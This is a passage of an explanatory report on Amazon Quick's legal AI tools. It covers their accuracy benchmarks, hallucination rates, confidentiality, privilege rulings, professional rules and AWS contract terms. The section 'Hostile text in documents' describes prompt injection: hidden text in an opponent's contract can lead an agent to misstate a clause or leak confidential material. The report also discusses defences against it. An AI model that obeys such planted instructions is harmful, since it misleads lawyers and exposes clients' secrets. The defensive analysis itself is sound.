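The count of 44 comes from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on 19 November. It met 96.3% of the individual requirements, but it met every requirement in only 27.1% of the tasks.

The two figures are compatible because small failure rates add up over a long task. Suppose a report has to meet 35 requirements and the agent has an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each one. Its chance of meeting all 35 is 0.963 to the 35th power, or about 27%.

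A report that misses one requirement out of 35 may still save a lawyer hours, but the lawyer doesn't know which requirement it missed. If the agent overlooked a clause that lets the laundry's biggest customer leave after a sale, the hotel group could pay far too much for the business. To find the omission, the lawyer might have to go back through the contracts.

The second test, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, is stricter in one respect, because work gets no credit if it contains a false statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The highest score was 20.8%, for OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2. The two sets of scores aren't comparable because the organisations used different judges and rules.

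In both tests, the models have general tools for handling files but not Quick's legal skills or connectors. Adding skills could raise or lower the scores, depending on how good the skills are. A good one might, for instance, prompt an agent to check every contract for a particular clause. Until somebody runs the tests on Quick itself, the results indicate only what the underlying models can do.

### Hallucinations

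A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that a language model presents as fact. Courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that AI made up, but hallucinations can also be harder to spot, such as a wrong notice period in a summary of a real contract. Artificial Analysis compared each piece of work with the documents the model had received and counted the errors that would mislead a reader about something substantive.

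| Model | Tasks passed | Requirements met | Serious hallucinations per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 6 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 62 |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | 9.4% | 91.2% | 36 |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 9.4% | 92.8% | 74 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 168 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 75 |

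The rate for Muse Spark 1.3 is 56 times that for Astra for Law. Muse Spark also met more of the requirements than any other model in the table, so a thorough report can still be inaccurate. A lawyer might be impressed by how much Muse Spark's reports covered and miss the one or two serious errors they contained on average.

A firm can't tell where Quick would fall in this range without knowing which models it uses. The partners' tools may use different ones. A firm could ask AWS and each partner which models their tools use and whether they will give notice before switching models.

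Connecting a model to legal sources reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. Drozdov and colleagues cite research by Magesh and Surani (2025) and others that found commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Those tools are now old, so the figures may not match current rates for any of AWS's partners.

### What happens when people use the tools

Benchmarks test AI working alone, whereas AWS intends an attorney to review Quick's drafts. The best evidence on people working with a legal AI tool comes from a randomised trial of Vincent, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026). The trial tested the 2024 version of Vincent, then owned by vLex, and its results had already appeared in a 2025 working paper.

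The researchers gave 127 law students six assignments, including a client email, a legal memo and a contract. *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) explains that each student did two assignments without AI, two with Vincent and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers assigned the tools at random and graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

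LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that Vincent improved the overall quality of the work by 8% to 15% on four of six assignments and cut the time taken by 14% to 37% on five. Most of the improvement in quality was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence that Vincent made the work more accurate was mixed. Neither tool improved the quality of the contract, a non-disclosure agreement.

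Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations in total. Work done with Vincent contained three, about as many as work done without AI. Two law firms and the two universities paid for the trial. vLex and OpenAI gave the students free access to their tools but provided no funding.

This trial is more relevant to Quick than the other studies because lawyers can now send questions to Vincent from Quick. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* cites the trial as evidence for the current product. But the students used Vincent directly, without Quick's model reworking its answers. Vincent has also changed since 2024, and experienced lawyers may gain less than students, or catch more errors. The contract result is a reason to be cautious about AWS's drafting skill, although one short agreement is limited evidence.

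Microsoft has released figures from everyday use of its Legal Agent, which reviews contracts in Word. More than 1,800 people used it in the six months after April 2026, Ambrogi reports. The agent suggested nearly 100,000 edits, and users kept about seven in ten. Microsoft also said the edits scored above 90% for fluency, 95% for conciseness and 85% for relevance in its own evaluations. It published no results from an independent benchmark.

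The seven in ten figure shows that users found most of the suggestions acceptable, but not that those edits were legally correct, since a busy lawyer can accept a bad one. It also omits contract problems for which the tool suggested no edit, the equivalent of the 250 missed documents in the privilege example. Users did not keep roughly 30,000 suggestions, and the figures don't show whether those were dangerous mistakes or matters of taste. AWS has released no comparable figures for its contract plugin.

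### How a firm can test Quick

A firm can measure some of this accuracy itself before relying on Quick. To test privilege review, it could run the documents from a closed case through Quick without the lawyers' privilege decisions, then compare Quick's results with those decisions. A senior lawyer should review the disagreements, because the original reviewers will have made mistakes too.

A new case has no earlier decisions to compare with, so the firm has to review a random sample of the documents Quick didn't flag. In the earlier example, 250 of the 93,750 unflagged documents were privileged, or about one in 375. A random sample of 1,500 would contain about four privileged documents. A sample of 300 would contain none about 45% of the time, and the firm might wrongly conclude that Quick had missed nothing.

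Even the larger sample gives only a rough answer. If the lawyers found four privileged documents among the 1,500, their best estimate would be 250 missed documents, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 640, which would put recall between 88% and 99%. If they found none in a sample of 300, more than 900 could still be missing, and recall could be as low as 84%.

Sampling the whole collection is less efficient when privileged documents are rare. Relativity's *Calculate accuracy* warns that some documents in a sample contribute nothing to a given statistic. A sample of 1,000 from all 100,000 documents would contain about 50 privileged ones, and only those 50 would help to measure recall. Redgrave had the same difficulty with its sample of 1,000, which contained 73 responsive documents, so the plausible range for the AI's recall was 16 percentage points wide.

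Reviewers checking a sample shouldn't know how the tool labelled each document. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* lists this knowledge as a source of bias, since reviewers who know that every document in the sample was judged irrelevant may be inclined to agree. A firm can avoid this by mixing in some flagged documents and hiding the labels.

The test also has to cover the lawyers' decisions. In the Redgrave study, a standard quality check put the human team's recall at 100%, but the true figure was 64%. Cameron explains that the check sampled only the documents the team had set aside, so it couldn't detect responsive documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. With Quick, a lawyer might overrule a correct privilege flag. Sampling only the unflagged documents would miss that mistake, so the firm should also sample the documents that lawyers removed from the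 privileged pile.

DLA Piper (2026) reads a recent US decision, Schulte, as indicating that a party using AI review need not disclose detailed performance figures to the other side unless someone shows a specific deficiency in what it handed over. The law firm still considers recall and precision important parts of a defensible review.

A firm can test the tools on contract and research work it has already finished. It could give Quick the other side's first draft from an old negotiation and see whether the plugin finds the clauses the firm's lawyers objected to, or ask research questions it has already answered for clients. The test should also count the time spent checking the output, since a draft that takes ten minutes to produce and two hours to correct may save no time. These tests are worth keeping and repeating during the preview, because AWS or a partner could change a model or a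 skill and the first results would no longer apply.

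## What happens to confidential and privileged material?

Before Quick can help with a case, a firm has to let it read clients' confidential documents, even if the firm is only testing it on a closed case. AWS explains fairly well where material goes inside Quick in general, but says much less about the legal tools. The law is also unsettled. US courts began to rule on AI and privilege in 2026, mostly in cases about people who used AI tools without a lawyer's direction.

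### Where a document goes

If the hotel group keeps its laundry contract in a document store, an agent can use a connector to open the contract when a lawyer asks about it, and the original stays in the store. The group can also add its files to a knowledge base. Quick then extracts their text in advance and keeps it in a searchable index, which gives the group a second copy to protect. AWS hasn't said which of the legal connectors only read documents and which also feed an index.

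According to AWS's *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick*, past conversations also persist and can inform later answers. If an agent quoted the contract's liability clause in a conversation, the clause could still be in Quick after the group deletes the contract from its store.

AWS keeps each customer's stored data in one "Region", a cluster of data centres in an area such as Oregon or Ireland. AWS's *Outbound connections and data egress in Amazon Quick* lists two exceptions: processing by the language model and outside connections that the customer has switched on.

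A lawyer's request, and the text sent with it, can be processed in another country. According to AWS's list of Regions, requests from customers in Virginia and Oregon stay in the United States, but those from London may go to Frankfurt, Ireland or Paris. The entries for Mumbai, Singapore and São Paulo are marked only "Global CRIS", which apparently means that processing can happen anywhere in AWS's network. That seems to conflict with AWS's statement that requests stay within the customer's geography. Customers can't change the routing, and the logs don't show where the model ran. A London firm therefore couldn't promise a client that the processing would stay in the UK.

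Connectors send material out as well as bringing it in. When an agent calls a partner's service, Quick sends the request along with context from the conversation. If a lawyer asked Vincent whether the hotel group could end its contract, Clio might also receive the facts of the dispute. Web search, which an administrator can disable, sends queries to outside search providers. A query that named both the hotel group and the laundry could reveal their dispute.

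AWS encrypts the data it stores. According to AWS's security guide, a firm that wants to control the encryption key for its chats and indexes must set up the key before anyone starts the first chat or creates the first knowledge base. Otherwise AWS uses its own key and the firm can't change it later, so even a casual trial could commit the firm to AWS's key.

According to the same guide, an administrator on the Professional or Enterprise plan can have Quick deliver chat logs to storage that the firm controls in its own AWS account. Each entry records the user, the time, the question, the answer, the connectors, the sources cited and any attached files. The firm decides how long to keep the logs. Since they can contain client secrets, someone with access to them could read about cases that Quick would not let them open.

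### Which promises AWS and Epiq have documented

AWS and Epiq have made five main promises about confidential material, some in published documentation and others only in statements to the press.

| Promise | Where it appears | What the documentation adds |
|---|---|---|
| AWS does not train models on customers' data | AWS's FAQ and security guide | It applies to every plan, free or paid |
| Stored data stays in its Region | AWS's user guide | Model processing and outside connections are exceptions |
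| Access follows a lawyer's permissions for each matter | AWS's emailed statement | The guide describes permissions by user, role, account and connector |
| An audit trail records each action | AWS's emailed statement | The guide describes chat logs that an administrator must set up |
| Data does not leave the platform where it lives | Epiq's launch announcement | Epiq has not published how the connection works |

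The promise about training is the best documented, but it covers only AWS. When Quick passes a question to Harvey or Clio, the law firm's contract with that company governs what happens to the question.

The audit trail may be incomplete. The chat logs in AWS's guide list the sources an answer cited, but the guide doesn't mention a field for documents the agent opened and didn't cite. If an agent read a file from the wrong client without citing it, those logs might not show it. The legal tools may keep a fuller record. A firm can check by asking an agent to read ten documents and then looking for all ten in the logs.

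Epiq's chief technology officer, Manish Vazirani, made the promise and also said that clients' existing security settings continue to apply, Robinson reports. Vazirani may mean that the original documents stay on Epiq's platform. But for Quick's model to summarise a witness's emails, Quick has to receive either the emails or Epiq's description of them. A firm should ask Epiq which of these Quick receives and whether it keeps the text afterwards.

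AWS generally advises against using preview features for critical work, which by any ordinary meaning includes deciding which documents to hand to an opponent. A cautious firm could start with public court filings or invented documents. If it then moves on to documents from a closed case, it should first check whether a court order or an agreement with the client required it to delete them when the case ended.

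### Walls between clients

Law firms sometimes act for clients whose interests conflict. One team might represent a hotel group that plans to sue a laundry, while another advises a bank that is lending the laundry money. The firm puts up an "ethical wall", a set of rules and permissions that keeps each team out of the other's files. If an AI agent told the bank's lawyers about the planned lawsuit, the firm would have breached its duty to the hotel group and might have to give up both clients.

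Whether Quick respects the wall depends largely on how the administrator sets up each connector. AWS's guide says a connector can do whatever its login details permit in the other program. If each lawyer signs in to the document store through Quick, the store can apply that lawyer's own permissions. If the administrator connects Quick with one key for the whole firm, the store may treat every request as coming from the same account, and the wall would then depend on Quick's settings alone. AWS also lets administrators connect an MCP server without a login, and its guide tells them to check for this.

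Overly loose permissions are a more ordinary danger. A partner may have shared a folder with the whole firm years ago and forgotten about it. Few colleagues would come across it, but an agent that searches every system could find it in seconds. In September AWS added custom permissions for each user and support for Microsoft Purview's tools for preventing data leaks. These give administrators more control, but someone still has to find the folder and correct its permissions.

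Copies of confidential material need their own access restrictions. According to AWS's guide to knowledge bases built on Amazon Q Business, Quick's predecessor, under one sign-in arrangement Quick automatically admits everyone who could already use the underlying index. A firm that used Q Business should check who has access to the index before connecting it to Quick.

The firm can test an ethical wall by creating an account with the same permissions as a lawyer who is barred from the client's files. The tester could ask Quick about the client by name, then about the subject of the case without naming anyone. The firm also needs to check old conversations, because a lawyer who changes teams may keep chats about the previous client.

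### How a client can lose privilege

Privilege depends on a communication's secrecy as well as its purpose. A client who shows a lawyer's letter to an outsider generally waives, or gives up, the privilege, and an opponent can then demand the letter.

US law also protects "work product", meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, such as a lawyer's notes on a witness. Showing work product to an outsider doesn't usually end the protection unless an opponent is likely to get hold of it.

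In February 2026 a federal judge in New York considered whether typing something into an AI tool counts as telling an outsider, a question he described as apparently new to American courts (Rakoff, 2026, *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*). Prosecutors had charged Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once it was clear that he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Anthropic's Claude to work out possible defences. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and his lawyers claimed that the documents were privileged.

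Rakoff ruled that Heppner's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. Claude is not a lawyer, so the exchanges were not between a client and a lawyer. They were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff found the purpose of the exchanges harder to judge, because Heppner wanted to discuss the results with his lawyers but they hadn't told him to use Claude. Heppner couldn't make the documents privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterwards.

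The work product claim also failed, because the lawyers had not asked for the documents and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. Rakoff added that Heppner had waived privilege over anything his lawyers had told him that he then typed into Claude. This may be the most worrying part of the opinion for a law firm, because a firm would be putting its lawyers' advice into Quick.

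Other courts have been more protective of work product, according to a tracker of rulings by the law firm Crowell (2026). In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan let a woman representing herself withhold records of her use of ChatGPT. The court treated ChatGPT as a tool, not a person, and said she could waive protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. In March, a Colorado court reached a similar result in *Morgan v. V2X* but ordered the plaintiff to name the AI tool.

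In October a Florida court held in *Fontainebleau Florida Hotel v. Boteach* that material prepared with an AI platform can be work product even if no lawyer asked for it, which departs from Rakoff's view. But the court refused to give the defendant's AI conversations blanket protection, and required the defendant to show that each document was prepared for a lawsuit.

In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue that Rakoff's ruling is flawed and would remove the privilege of a defendant who used an AI translator. They also worry that such rulings threaten the access to legal help that AI can offer.

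### Do the rulings reach a lawyer who uses Quick?

All four cases concerned a party's own conversations with an AI tool, not a lawyer's. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists questions that Heppner left open, including whether the law protects a lawyer's use of AI and whether a non-public tool would change the result. Herrick's *Navigating Litigation Privilege Risk in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that Rakoff did not address business versions of AI tools.

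A lawyer who uses Quick for a client is in a much stronger position than Heppner was, because the lawyer is preparing legal advice or a lawsuit and AWS promises not to train on the material. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent, as an accountant who helps a lawyer sometimes does. Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* (2026) concludes that confidential use under a lawyer's direction may fit the traditional requirements for privilege and work product.

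This is still a prediction about what courts will do. Rakoff's point about confidentiality also rested on Anthropic's right to disclose conversations to third parties, and a provider can promise not to train on conversations while keeping the right to disclose them. A firm should check what its contracts allow AWS and each partner to disclose, and to whom.

Employees who aren't lawyers are closer to Heppner's position. If a hotel manager asked Quick whether the group could get out of the laundry contract, no lawyer would be involved, and the answer might not be privileged even on an Enterprise plan. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that Rakoff's reasoning extends to some business services of this kind. It suggests setting up a legal chatbot as an agent of the company's lawyers and having them oversee its use. The hotel group's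 legal department could set up such an agent in Quick, give written instructions on when to use it and send disputes straight to a lawyer.

### Documents from the other side

In a lawsuit, lawyers also receive confidential documents that belong to the opponent. Courts often issue a protective order that limits what each side may do with them, and some orders now cover AI. In Morgan, the court barred the parties from uploading confidential material to an AI tool unless the provider's contract forbids training on it and lets the party have the data deleted (Smith, 2026, *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point*).

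In a second case, *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, the court banned "open-loop" AI tools for all discovery material, according to *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026). Open-loop tools are roughly those whose providers may keep or reuse what users enter. The court allowed secure, closed tools. Quick's terms on training should help it qualify as one, but a firm would have to check those terms against the order's exact wording.

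The most relevant ruling for Quick came in a Kansas trademark case, two days after AWS announced the legal tools. The protective order required a party to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting confidential material to an AI tool. Alan Tillman, who was representing himself against Airbnb, kept Airbnb's files on his own hard drive and gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, access to them. He argued that he had uploaded nothing. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland rejected the argument and treated access as submission.

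Wieland barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material but declined to ban AI from the whole case. She also made him pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing the sanctions motion. The ruling interprets one order, and either side may object to the ruling before the district judge.

Quick works much like Tillman's setup. Its desktop program can turn a folder on the user's computer into a searchable space, and its connectors can reach whole document stores. A lawyer who links a folder of the opponent's documents might breach a similar order without pasting in a page. A business account wouldn't be enough, since Tillman had one. He admitted that he couldn't certify what happened in the provider's backup systems. A firm facing the same clause would need written assurances about deletion from AWS and from any partner that received the material.

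### Documents handed over by mistake

A firm can also make the opposite mistake in a privilege review and give a privileged document to its opponent. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, if this happens in a federal case, the client keeps the privilege as long as the disclosure was a mistake, the client's side took reasonable steps to prevent it, and it promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. The client's lawyers must usually tell the other side, which then has to return the document, destroy it, or set it aside until the court settles the claim.

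If a firm used an AI tool, the dispute will probably be about the second condition. The official note on the rule says that using advanced software to screen for privilege may count as reasonable steps, depending on the circumstances. This would help a firm that tested its software and sampled the documents the tool didn't flag. A firm that relied on Quick without testing it would have a weaker case, because AWS has published no accuracy figures and cautions in its guide against using previews for critical work.

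Part (d) of the rule offers stronger protection by letting a federal judge order that disclosures connected with the case don't waive privilege. The order also holds in other federal and state cases, and it can apply regardless of how careful the lawyers were. A private agreement between the parties binds only them unless the judge makes it part of an order. A firm would be wise to ask for a 502(d) order before using an AI tool to review thousands of documents.

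Even so, the opponent's lawyers may already have read the document, and a court order can't make them forget it. Rule 502 also wouldn't have helped Heppner, because he typed his lawyers' information into Claude deliberately and outside any court proceeding.

### How much to record

Confidentiality is a reason to keep few records of what an agent read and wrote, but lawyers may need those records later. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a ruling in which a district judge held that the prompts an expert's team used to choose documents for her were part of the basis for her opinions. The other side was therefore entitled to them, but nobody had kept a complete set. A firm whose expert witness uses Quick should turn on chat logs before the expert starts.

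Such records also interest the US Department of Justice, which told prosecutors in a 3 December memo to consider whether a company can give a reliable account of what its AI systems did and what people told them to do. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, reports that prosecutors are also to ask whether choosing "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the AI provider doesn't store prompts or answers, was reasonable given the risks. The memo creates no new legal duties.

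Quick delivers its logs to the firm's AWS account, so the firm controls them, although AWS still hosts them. Work that passes through a partner is harder to reconstruct because the partner's system may hold part of the record. The firm could store logs by matter, restrict them to people inside the ethical wall and delete them on the same schedule as the rest of the file, unless a lawsuit or investigation requires the firm to keep them.

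### Hostile text in documents

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and it can confuse the two. Someone can exploit this by hiding an instruction in a document, an attack known as prompt injection. The laundry's draft contract might include a line in tiny white type telling AI tools to describe the liability cap as standard. A lawyer wouldn't see the line, but the agent would read it and might follow it. Worse, the hidden text could tell the agent to send confidential material somewhere else.

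AWS warns that any content from outside an organisation could carry such instructions, and lists uploaded files, web pages and whatever a connector returns among the possible routes. This is a difficult risk for lawyers to avoid, because they often have to read what their opponents wrote.

AWS uses several defences together and says that no single one will catch everything. Its guide describes automatic checks on users' requests, including checks for prompt attacks, and safety instructions to the model. But in the laundry example the lawyer's request is harmless and the attack is in the document, so a check on the request alone would miss it. By default, an agent must ask before it changes anything in another program, which gives the lawyer a chance to stop some attacks. This rule wouldn't prevent a misleading summary, and a web search can send words out of the firm without changing anything.

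Firms can also limit what each agent can reach. Classmethod's *Prompt Injection Countermeasures for Custom Chat Agents in Amazon Quick* (2026) recommends naming the exact sources and actions a custom agent may use. It also advises, based on AWS's guide, putting essential rules in reference documents, which stay in force when a user attaches other files. For the laundry dispute, the hotel group could create one agent that reads the laundry's documents but has no web search, email or access to other matters. That agent would have far less confidential material to leak and fewer ways to leak it. Hidden text could still distort its summary, so a lawyer would need to check important points against the original.

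## Who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake?

In the statement that Robinson quotes, an AWS spokesperson said that attorneys "retain control over decisions" such as which contract terms to accept and whether a document is privileged. So if the hotel group's lawyer accepts a liability cap that an agent recommended, AWS regards that as the lawyer's decision.

The lawyer's approval covers only the last decision. Before the lawyer sees a recommendation, the agent has chosen which contracts to compare and which clauses to mention. If it doesn't flag a privileged email, it has in effect decided that no lawyer will look at it. AWS gave two examples of decisions that a lawyer must approve but has not published a full list. It also didn't say who would compensate a client for a mistake.

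If an agent makes a mistake, state authorities can discipline the lawyer, a judge can penalise the lawyer or the client, and the client can sue the firm for negligence. The firm can then try to recover its losses from AWS. Nobody can discipline the agent, which has "no license to lose", according to *Who supervises the system?* (2026) by Meyers and Adler, the chief executive and the director of AI governance at Akerman, a large US law firm.

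### The professional rules, step by step

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers only in the version their state adopts. In July 2024 the ABA explained in Formal Opinion 512 how the rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory and mostly concerns lawyers who give a tool a task and read the result. Meyers and Adler argue that the rules don't directly address software that chooses its own next steps, and that lawyers now have to supervise "a system of delegated decisions".

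Suppose the hotel group has sued the laundry, and the hotel group's lawyer asks an agent to draft a motion (a formal request to the judge). The agent searches the case files, sends a legal question to Clio's Vincent, chooses which legal authorities to cite and writes the draft.

Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to be competent. Under Opinion 512, they don't have to be AI experts, but they need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, the ABA says a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not need to read every one if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

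The test would have to cover each step the agent takes, because accurate summaries aren't evidence that it found all the right contracts. A firm that hasn't tested Quick this way has little basis for checking only part of its work.

Rule 1.6 requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to keep client information confidential. The ABA wants lawyers to get the client's informed consent before they put that information into a tool that learns from what users enter. A standard clause in the engagement letter doesn't count as consent. AWS's promise not to train on customers' data removes much of that concern. But the agent may pass facts about the dispute to Vincent without first requesting approval, so before the work starts, the lawyer has to decide where the agent is allowed to send information.

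Rules 5.1 and 5.3 cover supervision. Rule 5.3 used to concern "nonlawyer assistants", such as paralegals. In 2012 the ABA changed "assistants" in its title to "assistance", and the rule's comments now cover services that depend on technology. Managing lawyers need to have policies and training in place, and a lawyer who directly supervises the work must make reasonable efforts to see that it meets professional standards.

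A lawyer is also responsible for an assistant's misconduct if the lawyer ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. If a disciplinary body applied this test to an agent, one bad answer alone would not make the lawyer guilty of misconduct. A lawyer who clicked "approve" without reading might not be found to have knowingly approved the mistake, but would have trouble showing reasonable supervision.

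Under Rule 3.3, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement to a court and must correct one that turns out to be false. In federal court, a lawyer who signs a motion also certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, so a lawyer can break this rule without knowing that an argument is wrong. The certification covers everything the agent did to produce the draft. Under a new Florida rule, a lawyer who signs a pleading represents that he or she has verified its legal authorities, including any that AI produced, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*.

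### New guidance on agents

Since Opinion 512, several state bars have addressed AI agents. Under the State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance*, lawyers are fully responsible for work done with AI, and controls and verification matter more as a system becomes more autonomous. Mohebbi and Brewer explain in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* that the guidance replaces a 2023 version and responds to a directive from the state's Supreme Court. Under this approach, a firm that lets Quick send contracts to Docusign without the firm's approval would need stronger checks elsewhere than a firm that approves each contract.

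*Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a proposed Florida Bar advisory opinion under which agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything that requires an attorney's own judgment. The bar gives the example of an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar. With broad access, it could set other agents to read the lawyer's emails, record meetings and notify the people invited, and each task has its own risks. Lawyers would also have to tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program or when an agent is recording them.

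An ethics committee is due to vote on the proposal in the second week of December, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring. AWS's contract plugin seems compatible with the proposal because an attorney approves every reply to the other side. An agent that settled the laundry dispute by exchanging offers on its own would not comply with it.

The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include a separate guideline on "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". The association placed it among the duties of supervision, right after a guideline on nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems. In August, a committee of the New York City Bar Association asked for a national framework within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. For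 now, a firm with offices in several states has to follow several sets of guidance.

### How courts have treated invented citations

The AI mistake judges have dealt with most is the citation of cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about invented material in court filings. It held more than 500 decisions from many countries by the end of 2025, and the total is certainly higher now. Many of the people involved had no lawyer.

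Courts have commonly fined lawyers a few thousand dollars, often also ordering them to pay some of the other side's costs. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023. Some judges have since gone further. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and publicly reprimanded them after concluding that fines weren't deterring others.

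A 2025 case in California, *Lacey v. State Farm*, is closer to the way an agent works, because the mistake passed from one lawyer to others. One lawyer prepared an outline with Google Gemini, Westlaw Precision and CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters, which has a connector in Quick, makes the last two. The lawyer sent the outline to colleagues at a second firm, who didn't know that AI had helped to write it and used it in a brief. Nobody checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

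Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute for the court, discovered the bad citations when he looked up decisions that had interested him. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them but did not penalise any lawyer individually. He also refused the request the brief was meant to support, which hurt the client. The same thing could happen within a single Quick request if a partner's tool returned a bad citation and Quick's model worked it smoothly into a memo.

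In September 2026, a federal judge in Florida refused a medical marijuana company's request to dismiss a rival's lawsuit and called the motion "sloppy lawyering at best and an AI hallucination at worst", according to Law360's *Judge Won't Toss Cannabis Co. Rival Suit, Criticizes AI Misuse*. The judge also warned the company's in-house counsel against further misuse of chatbots. The wording suggests that the judge saw no need to settle whether AI was to blame, since the motion was unacceptable either way.

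These cases cover only some of the mistakes an agent could make. An invented citation is easy to prove because anyone can check whether the case exists. If an agent overlooked the email that would have won the hotel group's lawsuit, the judge, the opponent and even the client might never know. The number of sanctions is therefore a poor measure of how often AI harms clients.

### England and Wales

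English judges take much the same view of the lawyer's duty. In June 2025 the High Court ruled on two cases together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. In the second, a claim for about £89 million, the claimant's side had cited 45 authorities, of which 18 did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court referred the solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such errors, and warned that the worst cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police.

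The two countries differ more in how they regulate firms. Most US states discipline individual lawyers, whereas the SRA also licenses firms and can examine an AI system before clients use it. In May 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover small debts, after confirming that the system would ask for the client's approval before each step and not propose case law, where the risk of hallucination is high. Named solicitors remain accountable for what the system produces. Quick has had no comparable examination, because AWS sells it as software and leaves the legal service to its customers.

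### Is a lawyer's sign-off enough?

A lawyer's sign-off protects the client only if the lawyer notices the agent's mistakes, and people who review a computer's suggestions often miss them. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82% to about 46%. Reading contracts is different work, but a senior lawyer shouldn't assume that experience is enough protection.

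There is less evidence from law. In the trial of Vincent described earlier, students missed hallucinations, mostly in work done with o1-preview, and the human reviewers in the Redgrave study often disagreed with the expert. A lawyer who approves an agent's work can therefore also be wrong, and the approval is a weaker check if the lawyer read the agent's answer before reaching their own.

AWS could reply that Quick gives lawyers better means of checking than a bare draft, since its timelines link to sources and AWS promises an audit trail. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) offers some support for this. It reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. An explanation made people less likely to accept wrong answers when it made the answers easier to check. A link that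 opens the laundry's delivery note at the right line does that, because the lawyer can confirm a date in seconds. A paragraph defending the agent's conclusion may persuade the lawyer without making the conclusion easier to check.

Links don't show what the agent left out. AWS has not published a comparison of lawyers reviewing Quick's work with and without links, so how much the links help is unknown.

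A firm can also use logs to check how carefully people reviewed an agent's work. If a log recorded that a lawyer had confirmed 300 privilege decisions in an hour, or one every 12 seconds, the firm would know that the lawyer had barely checked them. It could then slow the review down or divide it among more people.

A firm can also choose better times for a lawyer to approve the agent's work. If the lawyer in the laundry case first sees that work as a finished motion, 20 choices may already be part of it. Review would be easier if the lawyer approved the list of sources before the agent searched them, then the authorities it proposed to cite, and then the draft. This takes longer, but a mistake at the start would take less work to correct. The firm could test its reviewers by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many they catch.

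### What AWS's contracts provide

When a mistake gets through, the standard contract leaves most of the loss with the customer. The Service Terms (AWS, 2026) treat whatever a customer generates with Quick as the customer's own content. The Customer Agreement (AWS, 2026) makes customers responsible for their content and for nearly everything that happens under their accounts. If Quick applies the wrong privilege label, the law firm is therefore responsible for it under the contract.

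The legal tools are in preview, and AWS promises less for previews than for finished features.

| | Finished features of Quick | Preview features |
|---|---|---|
| Promise that the product works properly | None | None, with a warning of bugs and errors |
| Most that AWS will generally pay | What the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months | What the customer paid for the preview feature in the previous 12 months |
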